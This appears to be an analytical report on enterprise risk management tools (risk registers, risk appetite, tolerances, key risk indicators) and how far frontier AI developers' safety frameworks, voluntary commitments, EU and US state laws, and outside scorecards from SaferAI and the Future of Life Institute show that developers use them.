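# Public evidence on risk registers, risk appetite statements and risk indicators at frontier AI developers

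## What are risk registers, appetite statements and risk indicators?

Enterprise risk management is the process a firm uses to identify, rate, treat, monitor and report risks across the whole company. Banks, airlines and power companies do this with a few standard tools. A risk appetite statement sets out how much risk the firm is willing to take, and of what kind. Key risk indicators are measures the firm watches for signs that a risk is rising. A risk register is a running list of the firm's risks, who is responsible for each one and what that person plans to do about it.

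Risk registers, appetite statements and risk indicators are mainly for a company's internal use. The company may publish them, describe them or keep them private, so an outsider who finds nothing cannot tell whether they exist. This uncertainty matters more than usual for companies that train the most capable AI models, because much of the harm they worry about would fall on people outside the company.

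### Two guides to managing risk

Much of the vocabulary comes from two guides. One is *Risk management* (2018), published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and better known as ISO 31000. It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", so a risk can in principle be good as well as bad. In the repeating process it describes, a firm sets its criteria for judging risk, identifies its risks, analyses how likely and how serious each one is, and compares the results with the criteria. The firm then treats the risks that need treating, and monitors, records and reports. Top management is accountable for managing risk, and oversight bodies, such as a board, are accountable for overseeing it. ISO also asks management to establish the amount and type of risk that the organisation may or may not take, which is effectively a risk appetite, though ISO doesn't call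 it that.

All of this is guidance. Nobody can certify a company against ISO 31000, as ISO itself points out, so no developer can produce a certificate to show that it follows the standard. (A revision is under way: ISO had reached a committee draft by March 2026.)

The other guide, *Enterprise Risk Management* (2017), comes from COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, a private American body sponsored by five associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives. Its twenty principles range from board oversight and company culture to reporting. Two of them are that an organisation defines its risk appetite and that it takes a portfolio view of its risks, considering them together as well as individually. COSO also corrects some misreadings of its earlier edition by saying that enterprise risk management is "more than a risk listing" and is neither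 a department nor a checklist. A company could therefore keep a very good risk register and still not be practising enterprise risk management as COSO describes it.

An AI developer that falls short of COSO's guidance may be in much the same position as many ordinary companies. *From Guidance to Action* (Luttenton, Samp and Stone, 2026), a paper that COSO commissioned, reports a survey of risk leaders in which only 7% of programmes were fully integrated into strategy decisions and 54% were most commonly seen as a compliance or assurance function. The paper argues that registers and heat maps (grids that colour each risk by likelihood and severity) matter only if they change a decision, trigger an action, clarify who owns something or satisfy a regulator. One risk leader told the researchers that at firms without a regulatory "hammer", including large technology companies, risk management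 has to prove its value.

### From appetite to threshold

Risk appetite, the broadest of the terms, is the amount and kind of risk an organisation is willing to take in pursuit of its aims. *Understanding and Communicating Risk Appetite* (Rittenberg and Martens, 2012) describes a health care organisation that declares its lowest appetite for risks to safety and legal compliance, and a marginally higher one for risks to its strategy. An organisation can use such a statement to decide which aim takes priority when two conflict. But words such as "low" are vague, as Rittenberg and Martens concede, and staff can find them hard to apply.

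Risk tolerance applies the appetite to a particular risk. Rittenberg and Martens describe a firm that will not accept more than a 5% chance that a new line of business cuts its operating earnings by more than 5% over ten years. This tolerance specifies a severity, a probability and a period, so someone could in principle check a business plan against it. A lender in the same guide wants losses on bad loans to stay within 0.25% of its loan book and expects serious remedial work if they exceed 0.28%.

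The meaning of "tolerance" varies slightly between fields. Rittenberg and Martens define it as the acceptable variation around an objective. In writing on AI risk, it usually means a stricter limit, the maximum level of a specific risk that will be accepted, ideally given as a severity and a probability over a period. The rest of this report uses that meaning.

Neither term implies that a particular level of risk is right. Rittenberg and Martens ask only that a firm state its appetite clearly enough to manage by, taking into account shareholders' interests and the size of the risk. They mention a company that ignored many health and safety rules because the fines were cheaper than compliance. The company knew it had a high appetite for fines, but it had not considered that the government might shut it down.

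A tolerance is also not much help day to day, because nobody can directly observe a 5% probability. A key risk indicator is something people can measure that shows how high a risk is, with a threshold that triggers action. *Developing Key Risk Indicators to Strengthen Enterprise Risk Management* (Beasley, Branson and Hancock, 2010) distinguishes these from performance indicators, which mostly record what has already happened. For example, last quarter's unpaid bills are a performance indicator, while the published accounts of the company's 25 largest customers are a risk indicator, because signs of financial trouble appear there before a bill goes unpaid.

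One example of a risk indicator is the price of petrol, which a chain of buffet restaurants tracks. When petrol prices rise, families have less to spend on eating out, so the chain switches its advertising to cheaper meals before it loses customers. Indicators closer to the root cause of a risk give managers more time to act. Managers decide in advance what threshold will trigger a response and what that response will be.

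A key control indicator is a measurable sign of how well a safeguard works, with a level it must reach.

The register brings these pieces together. For each risk, it lists the risk owner, the person or role accountable for managing it. It also records the inherent risk (the level before any controls), the residual risk (the level after controls), the controls themselves, the indicators and the planned actions.

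### One row of a bank's register

In this invented example, a bank's board adopts an appetite statement: "We have a low appetite for interruptions to our customers' payments." That gives little guidance to an engineer who wants to postpone a server upgrade, so management adds a tolerance of no more than a 5% chance in any year that card payments stop for longer than four hours.

The engineers reckon that a long outage needs two things to go wrong. The main system has to fail, and the standby data centre has to fail to take over. They also know that the main system fails more often when it is busy. With peak load at 70% of capacity they expect 0.3 failures a year; at 80% they expect 0.5, and at 90% a full one. The row in the register looks like this:

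| Field | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Risk | Card payments stop for more than four hours |
| Owner | Head of payment operations |
| Inherent risk | High: about 26% a year |
| Control | Standby data centre |
| Residual risk | Low: about 2.4% a year |
| Key risk indicator | Peak load on the main system: now 70% of capacity, threshold 80% |
| Key control indicator | Drills in which the standby takes over in time: now 92%, minimum 90% once load reaches 80% |
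| Planned action | Infrastructure manager to add server capacity by the end of September |

The inherent figure is calculated as if there were no standby. An average of 0.3 failures a year gives roughly a 26% chance of at least one in a year. The standby works in 92% of drills, so about 8% of failures would become long outages. The chance of a long outage is therefore about 0.3 × 0.08 = 0.024, or 2.4% a year, which is well within the tolerance.

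Then business picks up and peak load reaches 80%. Nothing has broken, but the indicator has hit its threshold. Under the bank's rules, the head of payment operations must tell the risk committee within one working day, and the bank must not sign up new merchants until the committee has seen drill results of at least 90%. That figure comes from the bank's tolerance of 0.05 long outages a year. With 0.5 failures expected a year, the standby can fail at most one time in ten. The bank's drill result is 92%, so it passes. If load rose to 90%, with one failure expected a year, the standby would have to work 95% of the time, and the bank would have to improve it or reduce the load.

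### Frontier developers and their safety frameworks

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are obvious examples. All three belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, as do Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models, whatever the company calls it. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first ones in late 2023. More than a dozen other firms have since published their own, after signing voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

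The frameworks cover a short list of dangers, most commonly help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, serious cyberattacks, and AI systems that act on their own in ways nobody intended. They centre on capability thresholds, which describe levels of model ability at which the developer says stronger safeguards are needed. According to the Frontier Model Forum, once a model has crossed a threshold, the developer usually also has to judge whether, with its safeguards in place, it can acceptably release the model or train it further. This approach has the same if-then structure as the bank's rule that if load reaches 80%, the standby must work nine times in ten.

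Safety frameworks are narrower than enterprise risk management, which is meant to cover anything that could keep a company from meeting its objectives, from lawsuits to a lost data centre. The Forum presents the frameworks as an extra layer for the most extreme risks, on top of broader AI risk policies that it says many developers maintain. So when a framework lacks some standard element, that element may be in a document the company has never published, or it may not exist.

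Another difference is who bears the risk. A bank that cannot process payments loses money and customers, so it bears a fair part of the harm itself. If a model helped someone build a biological weapon, most of the people hurt would have no connection to the developer. The developer could correctly rate that risk as moderate for its own objectives, and the public would still have reason to object.

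Many frameworks also discuss marginal risk, which is the risk one developer adds, given the risk that other developers' models already pose. If a rival's model already gives an attacker the same help, one more such model adds little risk. The Frontier Model Forum sees a case for measuring risk this way, since a developer bound to a fixed historical baseline could fall behind less careful competitors. It also warns of "risk creep", in which each company can truthfully report that it added only a little to the existing risk while the total keeps rising.

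### Tolerance, capability and safeguards

In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) make the fullest attempt to apply the standard tools to AI. Nearly all of them worked at SaferAI, which had already criticised the companies' frameworks. They propose a register with much the same fields as the bank's, but their scheme centres on tying indicators to a tolerance.

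A developer starts with its risk tolerance, such as no more than a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. It then picks key risk indicators. The most important is model capability, so a capability threshold is one type of indicator threshold, but developers should also watch outside signs such as growing criminal use of language models. To measure its safeguards, the developer picks key control indicators, such as how well it protects the model from theft or how often users get round the model's refusals. The developer pairs each risk indicator threshold with a level that a control indicator must reach. In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, if a model scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, the developer must maintain "cyber security level 3" to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year.

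Setting any two of the three quantities determines the third. The reason is simple enough to write down. Let R(K, C) be the risk that remains when the risk indicator stands at K and the control indicator at C. R rises with K, because a more capable model can do more damage, and falls with C, because better safeguards stop more of it. The tolerance T is a ceiling, so the developer needs R(K, C) ≤ T. At the ceiling itself there is one equation in three quantities. For the bank, the risk is approximately the number of failures a year times the share that the standby misses, and the equation can be solved in any direction:

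- With a tolerance of 5% and 0.5 failures a year, the standby must work at least 90% of the time.
- With a tolerance of 5% and a standby that works 90% of the time, the bank can live with 0.5 failures a year, so it must hold its load to 80%.
- With 0.5 failures a year and a standby that works only 80% of the time, the bank is accepting roughly a 10% chance of a long outage each year, whether or not anybody has written that down.

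Campos and colleagues think the safeguards available to AI developers are mostly more or less fixed, because few strong ones exist against the worst risks. A developer can therefore really only vary how capable a model it builds. If it cannot reach the required level of control, they argue, it must pause development until it can.

A developer that publishes a capability threshold and a set of safeguards, but no risk tolerance, has still accepted some level of risk, and most outsiders cannot work out that level from the company's documents. Campos and colleagues would prefer regulators to set the tolerance, as in aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Until a regulator does so for AI, they want developers to set and document their own. They also treat a tolerance as a total to be divided among risks, so a company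 keen on coding ability might allot more of it to the risk of cyberattacks and leave less for other risks.

R is the weak point because nobody has a record of AI-enabled catastrophes comparable to the years of failure logs a bank can use to estimate how load turns into outages. Campos and colleagues propose filling this gap by breaking each route to harm into steps and asking experts to put numbers on them. For instance, a panel might work out which hacking task a model would have to master to raise a criminal group's odds of getting malware into an S&P 500 company by ten percentage points. They acknowledge that this is not good enough yet, and that current methods cannot rigorously show that a given level of safeguards keeps risk under a given tolerance. Without a usable R, the relation still holds, but nobody can solve it for a number. It is still useful because it requires a developer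 to name the tolerance, the threshold and the safeguard level, and to argue in public for the link between them.

### What an outsider can see

Suppose a journalist wanted to know whether the invented bank really kept its register. The bank might say so in its annual report. It might publish the row on payment outages, which would be stronger evidence because other people could check whether the numbers were consistent. An outside examiner might inspect the register and report on it. Or load might reach 80% one December, and the bank might follow its own rule and stop signing up merchants, even in its busiest month.

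Public evidence for a tool has four grades, from weakest to strongest: the company says the tool exists, its contents are published, an outsider has inspected it, or events show it in use. A company's statement alone is weak evidence. Silence is even weaker evidence of whether the tool exists, because a company could have an excellent register that it has never mentioned publicly.

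## What do developers have to publish, and what can it prove?

If nobody has ever required a developer to publish a risk register, readers can infer little from the fact that it hasn't. Five sets of rules and promises now shape what developers disclose: a pledge that companies made in Seoul in 2024, a questionnaire that the OECD runs for the G7 countries, a European code of practice, and laws in California and New York. None requires a risk register, a risk appetite statement or key risk indicators by name, but all except the questionnaire require some of the same contents under other names. The European code comes closest to standard risk management, but most of what companies write under it goes to the regulator and is not published.

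### Voluntary promises

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, as well as some that few people would call frontier developers, such as IBM and Samsung. Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025.

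The main commitment is to set out "thresholds at which severe risks posed by a model or system" would, without adequate safeguards, be "deemed intolerable". Companies also promise to explain how they chose the thresholds and to monitor how close their models come to them. They may continue developing a model, or release it, only if they judge that the residual risk will stay below the threshold. If no safeguards can keep the risk that low, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

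Under the Seoul promise, companies can define an intolerable level of risk by what a model can do, by estimates of risk, or by the safeguards in place. The level they set can be a risk tolerance, but a developer can keep the promise without stating a probability. With the same freedom, the invented bank could call "peak load at 80%" its tolerance and never mention the 5% chance of a long outage.

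Monitoring how close a model is to a threshold amounts to watching a risk indicator, but the commitments contain nothing like a risk register. Companies commit to "continuously reviewing internal accountability and governance frameworks" and to "assigning roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources", but not to naming an owner for each risk. They promise public transparency about all this, except where it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Even then, they should share the more detailed information with trusted parties such as their home governments. A company that kept a private register could reasonably claim to comply.

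Most of the signatories published a framework. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reported in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that four more companies had signed by December 2025, bringing the total to twenty. It listed twelve that had published frameworks: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI also counted twelve in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. A generous count would reach fourteen by including IBM, which had summarised its existing AI governance without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung, which had published a framework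 for AI that runs on its devices.

No later full count seems to exist. The known changes in 2026 were at companies already among the twelve. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. One of the six may have published a framework since December 2025 without anyone adding it to a list.

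A published framework can also fall short of what the commitments describe. In METR's comparison, nine of the twelve frameworks had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. Only six had all three: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. On a strict reading, six of twenty signatories had fully kept the promise by the end of 2025. That may be too strict, because the commitments don't require capability thresholds specifically, and several of the frameworks have changed since.

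Voluntary commitments can also weaken. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) cites the same index as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had replaced it with anything durable. The Seoul text lets companies change their approach as long as they explain the changes publicly.

The G7's questionnaire is less demanding. It is based on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, which the G7 countries agreed in 2023 through the Hiroshima Process. Since February 2025 the OECD has collected companies' written answers about how they apply the code, and it publishes them on its website. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the first to take part. The questions include how a company classifies AI risks and how it fits risk management into its governance. A company could answer all of them in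 general terms even if it had no risk register, risk tolerance or risk indicators, and the OECD does not audit the answers.

### The European code

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which it calls models "with systemic risk". In July 2025, the European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which offers those providers a way to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined that month, but the Act's duties also apply to providers that don't sign. Independent experts drafted the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* assuming it would concern only about 5 to 15 companies.

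Under the chapter, each company writes a framework that describes and justifies its "systemic risk acceptance criteria". It normally has to define tiers for each risk it has identified. The tiers must be measurable and based on model capabilities, and at least one must lie beyond what the model can already do. The company must then justify why using these tiers keeps each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. That last step matches COSO's portfolio view of risk.

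This is a risk tolerance under another name, and the company must act on it by proceeding with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. The tolerance doesn't have to include a number, though. Companies must estimate the probability and severity of each risk, but they can express the estimate, for example, as a word such as "moderate", a grid entry such as "unlikely" paired with "high" impact, or a range of percentages set against a range of damage in euros.

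The acceptance decision must also include a safety margin. The invented bank used a margin of two percentage points in its standby drills, but an AI developer's margin has to allow for more kinds of error. The model may improve after the tests, the tests may have missed some of its capabilities, and users may get around the safeguards. The company chooses the size of the margin, but under the chapter it must be "appropriate".

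Before release, the company sends a model report to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report contains the detailed case for accepting the risks, including the safety margins, and the foreseeable conditions under which that case would no longer hold. It must also compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities. These are close to what risk managers call residual and inherent risk. For its most capable models, the company generally has to update the report at least every six months.

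Companies must also assign responsibility for oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance across the organisation, from the board down to operational teams. The chapter's model arrangement includes an executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or products.

Together, these documents could fill in most of the bank's register. They would provide a list of risks, which must include weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They would also provide owners, risk ratings before and after safeguards, descriptions of the safeguards, and plans for new ones over the next six months. The tiers would serve as indicator thresholds. The column for key control indicators would be the weakest, because the safeguards must be "sufficiently robust" but the company doesn't have to set a level of performance for each one.

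A company can comply with the code without having a risk register. It must keep track of its risk processes and key decisions, but it need not hold those records "in one medium or place" and may compile them when the AI Office asks.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 (2025) has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, internal governance and the risks of using models inside the company.

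The duty to describe thresholds covers part of what a risk indicator does, but the law does not require a risk register. A risk tolerance needs both a severity and a probability, and the law sets only the severity. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Companies do not have to state what probability of such an incident they would accept.

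SB 53 makes the published documents more trustworthy than ordinary corporate writing. It prohibits a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about how it follows its framework, with an exception for statements made reasonably and in good faith. But the fine is at most $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the revenue of any company that could incur it. A company that must comply with its own framework also has a reason to word it loosely.

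*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, examines the law a year after its passage. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and public bodies are supposed to check the companies' claims. So far, the state has trusted companies more than public bodies have checked their claims. The report treats some basic questions as open, including which companies the law should cover and how detailed a framework should be. It recommends that California strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

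It takes a broadly favourable view of the law, and some of its contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives the incident reports. Even by its account, the first year has given the public mainly documents that the companies wrote about themselves. The state's first summary of incidents is not due until January 2027.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, after the legislature had brought it close to California's law. According to the law firm Davis Polk, large developers must publish much the same framework as in California, so they must again disclose thresholds but not a risk register or a stated risk tolerance. They must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and repeat violations can cost up to $3 million. Registration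 has already opened, and on 17 November the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

New York's choice of regulator could matter more than the text of its act. The state chose its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers and so regularly sees risk registers. The department can write further rules under the act and might one day require risk documents more like a bank's, though nothing so far shows that it plans to. Davis Polk also notes that a federal order of December 2025 raised the prospect of lawsuits against state AI laws.

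### Legal frameworks beside voluntary ones

The new duties have led some companies to keep two frameworks. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026, alongside the Preparedness Framework it has had since 2023. OpenAI (2026) says the older document is still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks and includes practices that go beyond the law. The newer one applies its relevant parts to specific legal obligations. Anthropic made a similar split in December 2025, when it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary policy.

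Anyone looking for a company's position on risk therefore has to check which document they are reading. OpenAI's legal framework sets the threshold for severe harm at about 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework set it at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, according to a comparison by the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI adopted the lower threshold to comply with California's law, so the difference doesn't mean that the company became more cautious.

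OpenAI's legal framework is the complete framework that California law requires, but for Europe it is only the public summary of a fuller Safety and Security Framework, which the code requires the company to give to the AI Office unredacted. So OpenAI has at least one fuller risk document that the public has not seen.

### Who sees which document

| Document | What the regulator receives | What the public receives |
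|---|---|---|
| EU safety framework | Full text, within five business days of approval | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| EU model report | Full text, normally by the time of release | A summary, on the same condition |
| EU serious incident report | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Nothing required |
| California and New York safety frameworks | The published text | The published text, with redactions explained |
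| California and New York model transparency reports | The published text | Summaries of risk assessments and their results |
| California and New York summaries of risks from internal use | Normally every three months | Nothing required |
| California critical incident report | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Anonymised, combined information each year from 2027 |
| New York critical incident report | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Nothing required |

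California exempts both incident reports and internal-use summaries from its public records law. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes a secure channel for states to share the confidential reports with each other. This would let more officials read the reports, but not the public.

There is a case for this secrecy. A full account of how a model's safeguards failed could help an attacker, and a company may be more candid with a regulator if its competitors can't read the file. But outsiders then have to trust that the regulator read the file and noticed what was missing.

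### What a document can prove

In its legal framework, OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but it gives none of the estimates. This is the lowest grade of evidence, a company's own statement. It has some value because a false statement could bring a penalty in California, but readers can't tell whether the estimates are careful calculations or rough guesses.

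The same framework sets out OpenAI's risk tiers in full, so for them it reaches the next grade, published contents. Anyone can ask whether the tiers are measurable or whether a given model has reached one. Readers still can't tell whether staff use the tiers shortly before a launch.

An outside inspection can partly settle that if the inspector had proper access and the public learns the result. European model reports have to include any available reports from independent evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality allows, but the full versions go to the AI Office. In California, a large developer has to summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" in assessing a model. It could do so by naming the evaluator and the dates, without giving the evaluator's conclusions.

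The strongest grade of evidence is an event that shows the tool in use, such as a launch that a company delays because an indicator crossed its threshold. Incidents can also provide this evidence, because they test whether the safeguards and the response plan work. In Europe the company must send the AI Office an analysis of the incident's root cause, including any safeguard that failed. California's yearly report will combine and anonymise its cases, so readers won't be able to match a failure to a developer. Unless a company or a journalist discloses an event, the public will mostly have to rely on statements and published contents.

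How much silence proves depends on how likely a company would be to speak if it had the tool. Suppose an outsider thinks the odds are even that a developer keeps a risk register. Suppose also that 95% of developers with a register never mention it in public (an invented figure), and that developers without one never claim to have one. The outsider searches and finds nothing. The chance that the developer has a register is now:

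(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.49

The empty search lowers the estimate only from 50% to 49%. If a law required publication and 95% of the developers with a register complied, the same result would lower the estimate from 50% to about 5%.

No rule requires developers to publish a risk register, so the lack of a published one is little evidence that a company doesn't have one. California requires a company to describe what kind of material it has cut from a published document and why, but that doesn't cover a register that never had to be in the document. The absence of capability thresholds is much stronger evidence, because a large developer whose Californian framework had nothing on them would either lack them or be breaking the law.

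A company's public documents may leave out its risk tolerance. European companies must give the AI Office their criteria for accepting risk, but they need to publish only a summary, and the code does not require them to mark what they removed. OpenAI's public text refers to "acceptable levels" of risk but gives no probability for them. The fuller version given to the AI Office may include one, or OpenAI may never have set one.

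## How have outside assessors scored the developers?

No rule requires developers to publish a risk register or a numerical risk tolerance, so outsiders have had to score whatever the companies published. SaferAI, the nonprofit whose researchers proposed tying indicators to a tolerance, has scored twelve safety frameworks point by point. The Future of Life Institute grades nine companies on a wider range of conduct. Zach Stein-Perlman, working alone, ran a scorecard called AI Lab Watch until September 2025. SaferAI and the Institute both rank Anthropic first and OpenAI second, with poor marks for each, and disagree most about Meta.

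These assessors read documents, and the Institute also read survey answers. They did not examine a company's register or watch it make a decision, so even a high score would not count as an outside inspection of the tool.

### SaferAI's 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues, four researchers at SaferAI, broke their organisation's scheme for managing AI risk into 65 criteria. The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

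- Risk identification is about how a company finds its risks, including those nobody has listed yet.
- Risk analysis and evaluation is about setting a risk tolerance and turning it into risk and control indicators.
- Risk treatment is about the safeguards and the checks on whether they still work.
- Risk governance is about who decides, who can object and who audits.

Each criterion gets one of seven marks: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A mark of 0% means the framework never mentions the topic, 50% means it treats the topic adequately but with important gaps, and 100% means nobody could reasonably ask for more. The marks are further apart in the middle of the scale because Stelling and colleagues think finer distinctions there would be false precision.

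The criteria carry very different weights. Whether a framework covers the main risks in the research literature counts for 5% of the final score (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25). That criterion is half of its group, the group is 40% of risk identification, and risk identification is a quarter of the total. Whether every key risk has a clear owner counts for about 1.6% (0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25).

At SaferAI, one researcher scored the first three dimensions and a second scored governance. Two others then checked the scores and the reasons for them, and the team revised until little disagreement remained. SaferAI publishes its reason for each score, so readers can challenge it. But the checkers saw the first scores before forming their own views, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if two people had scored the same framework separately.

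SaferAI scored only the companies' frameworks. In its 2024 round, it had also given credit for research papers and model cards (the documents that companies publish about individual models). It stopped because this favoured large companies that publish a lot, and because one good test of one model is not a standing commitment. As a result, a company gets no credit for good practice that it describes elsewhere.

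### Low marks for everyone

| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 24% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 22% | 18% |
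| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 17% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Peer ceiling | 47% | 28% | 54% | 75% | 51% |

The overall column is the average of the four dimension scores. These figures come from the results tables in the paper's March 2026 revision. Parts of the revision's text and an appendix still give figures from the first version, such as 35% for Anthropic overall (34% in the newer tables) and 30% for Meta on risk analysis (27% in the newer tables).

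The scores also apply to documents that have since changed. SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In February 2026, while the researchers were finishing their revision, Anthropic released version 3, which removed the company's commitment to pause unilaterally. The study also predates the legal framework that OpenAI published in May 2026. Even so, the top two scores are still the most detailed public assessment of either company.

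No company scored as high as 50% in any dimension. The highest score in risk analysis, which covers most of what a bank would put in its risk appetite statement and list of indicators, was 28%. None of the twelve companies stated a risk tolerance as a severity together with a probability, and most had no process for finding risks outside the familiar categories.

Experience of ordinary corporate governance seems to have helped some companies and not others. Microsoft and NVIDIA did better on governance than on risk analysis, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that the two companies drew on their existing compliance systems. Google DeepMind belongs to a company with at least as extensive compliance systems, yet it scored 11%. Google may have left its existing arrangements out of the framework, and assessors using this method cannot distinguish that from not having them.

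### What the peer ceiling means

The peer ceiling is the score a company would get if it adopted the best published practice among the twelve companies on each of the 65 criteria. Stelling and colleagues combined the highest mark on each criterion using the usual weights and got 51%, nearly three times the median.

Each commitment behind that 51% already appears in at least one company's framework, so the low scores can't all be due to commitments that no company is able to make, though making a commitment doesn't show that a company can keep it. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the best mark went to a company outside the five that the study treats as leading in capability (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). The leaders may have something to learn from smaller rivals, or a company with less capable models may find it easy to promise a great deal because it doesn't expect to have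 to deliver soon.

The gap between the median and the ceiling is 55 percentage points for governance, 33 for treatment, 31 for identification and 11 for analysis. Stelling and colleagues think the governance gap could be a problem of adoption. Risk committees, risk officers and internal auditors have a long history in banking, aviation and nuclear power, and developers could copy them. Risk analysis may instead need methods that don't exist yet.

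That contrast is less sharp than the published numbers make it look, because the 28% ceiling for risk analysis appears to be a mistake. It is exactly OpenAI's own score. For the ceiling to be that low, no company could have beaten OpenAI on any criterion in the dimension, and Meta did better on defining a tolerance. The paper's appendix gives separate ceilings for the two parts of risk analysis: 23% for setting a tolerance, which has a weight of 35%, and 48% for putting it into practice, which has a weight of 65%. Together they give:

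0.35 × 23% + 0.65 × 48% ≈ 39%

The appendix uses slightly older scores, but the differences are too small to account for the 28%. With a ceiling of 39%, the gap for risk analysis is about 22 points and the overall ceiling rises to about 54%. Risk analysis still has the lowest ceiling and the smallest gap, so SaferAI's explanation may well be right. But the median developer could more than double its risk analysis score by adopting practices that other companies already use.

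### Grades from a panel

The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has a much wider scope, covering nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains: safety frameworks, risk assessment, current harms, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, news reports and a 35-question survey, which five of the nine companies answered.

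Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew about. They included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance institute at Oxford. The index sets no fixed weights within a domain, so each reviewer decided what mattered most. The Institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the domain grades.

| Company | Safety frameworks | Overall | Overall score (A+ = 4.3) |
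|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | C- | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D- | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | F | 0.33 |

OpenAI's overall grade is a C+ in the index's text but a C in its table. The table looks right, since OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just below 2.3, the value of a C+.

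Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral had no published framework to grade. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D- rather than an F partly because reviewers credited them for having safety teams, so their grade does not measure the quality of a framework.

Reviewers' complaints about the five companies that had a framework were much the same as SaferAI's. Thresholds were rarely quantitative, so the public could not tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. Reviewers also saw little independent authority, objecting that OpenAI's leaders can override the company's safety advisers, that Google DeepMind's framework has no audit mechanism, and that nobody at xAI has a defined power to act when a model crosses a threshold.

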